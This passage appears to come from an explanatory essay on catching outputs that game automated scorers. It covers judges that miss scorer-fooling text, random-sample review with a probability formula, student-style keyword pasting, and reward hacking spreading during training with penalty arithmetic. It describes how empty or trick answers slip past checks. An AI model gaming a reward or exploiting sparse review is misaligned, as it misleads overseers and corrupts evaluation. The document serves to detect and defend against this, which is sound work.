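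This design is seriously flawed when someone is gaming the scorer, because text that fools the scorer gets a score above the upper threshold and never reaches the judge. A decision model's confidence is only a partial safeguard. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant changes flipped 30 per cent of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. However, an emotional tone could flip even confident verdicts.

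The remedy is to review a random sample of the accepted texts, whatever their scores. If a share e of them are empty and a reviewer reads n, the chance of finding at least one is

```
1 − (1 − e)^n
```

If one text in a hundred is empty, a sample of 100 will contain at least one empty text 63 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 will contain one 95 per cent of the time. The required sample hardly depends on the size of the collection, so 300 texts are enough for a million answers as well as for ten thousand. Under the assumptions above, a person would need 15 hours to read them. A language-model judge would cost less than a dollar, but it might make the same mistakes as the filter. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study of rubric grading in which about 96 per cent of language-model verdicts on a decision model's most confident errors repeated the wrong answer. A person should therefore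 read at least part of the sample.

Random checks work best when scores are used to rank systems. A reader who looked at a few outputs would notice a caption that never changes, a question copied five times or a summary that is only a full stop. Checks protect individual marks less well, because an unread exam answer keeps its mark. If a teacher reads one assignment in ten, a student who pastes keyword lists into ten assignments has a 35 per cent chance that the teacher reads none of them.

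In training, a trick that raises the reward spreads, which makes it easier to find. Once it appears in half the answers, a sample of five will include it 97 per cent of the time. Reviewers have to keep checking throughout the run because the model's output changes. Developers could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reviewer finds an empty answer, but the penalty would have to be large. If a trick adds 0.3 to the reward and reviewers check 5 per cent of answers, the penalty must exceed 0.3/0.05, or 6, to outweigh the gain on average. Such rare, large penalties would make training erratic, so it is usually more practical to use the sample to decide when to stop the run and repair the scorer.
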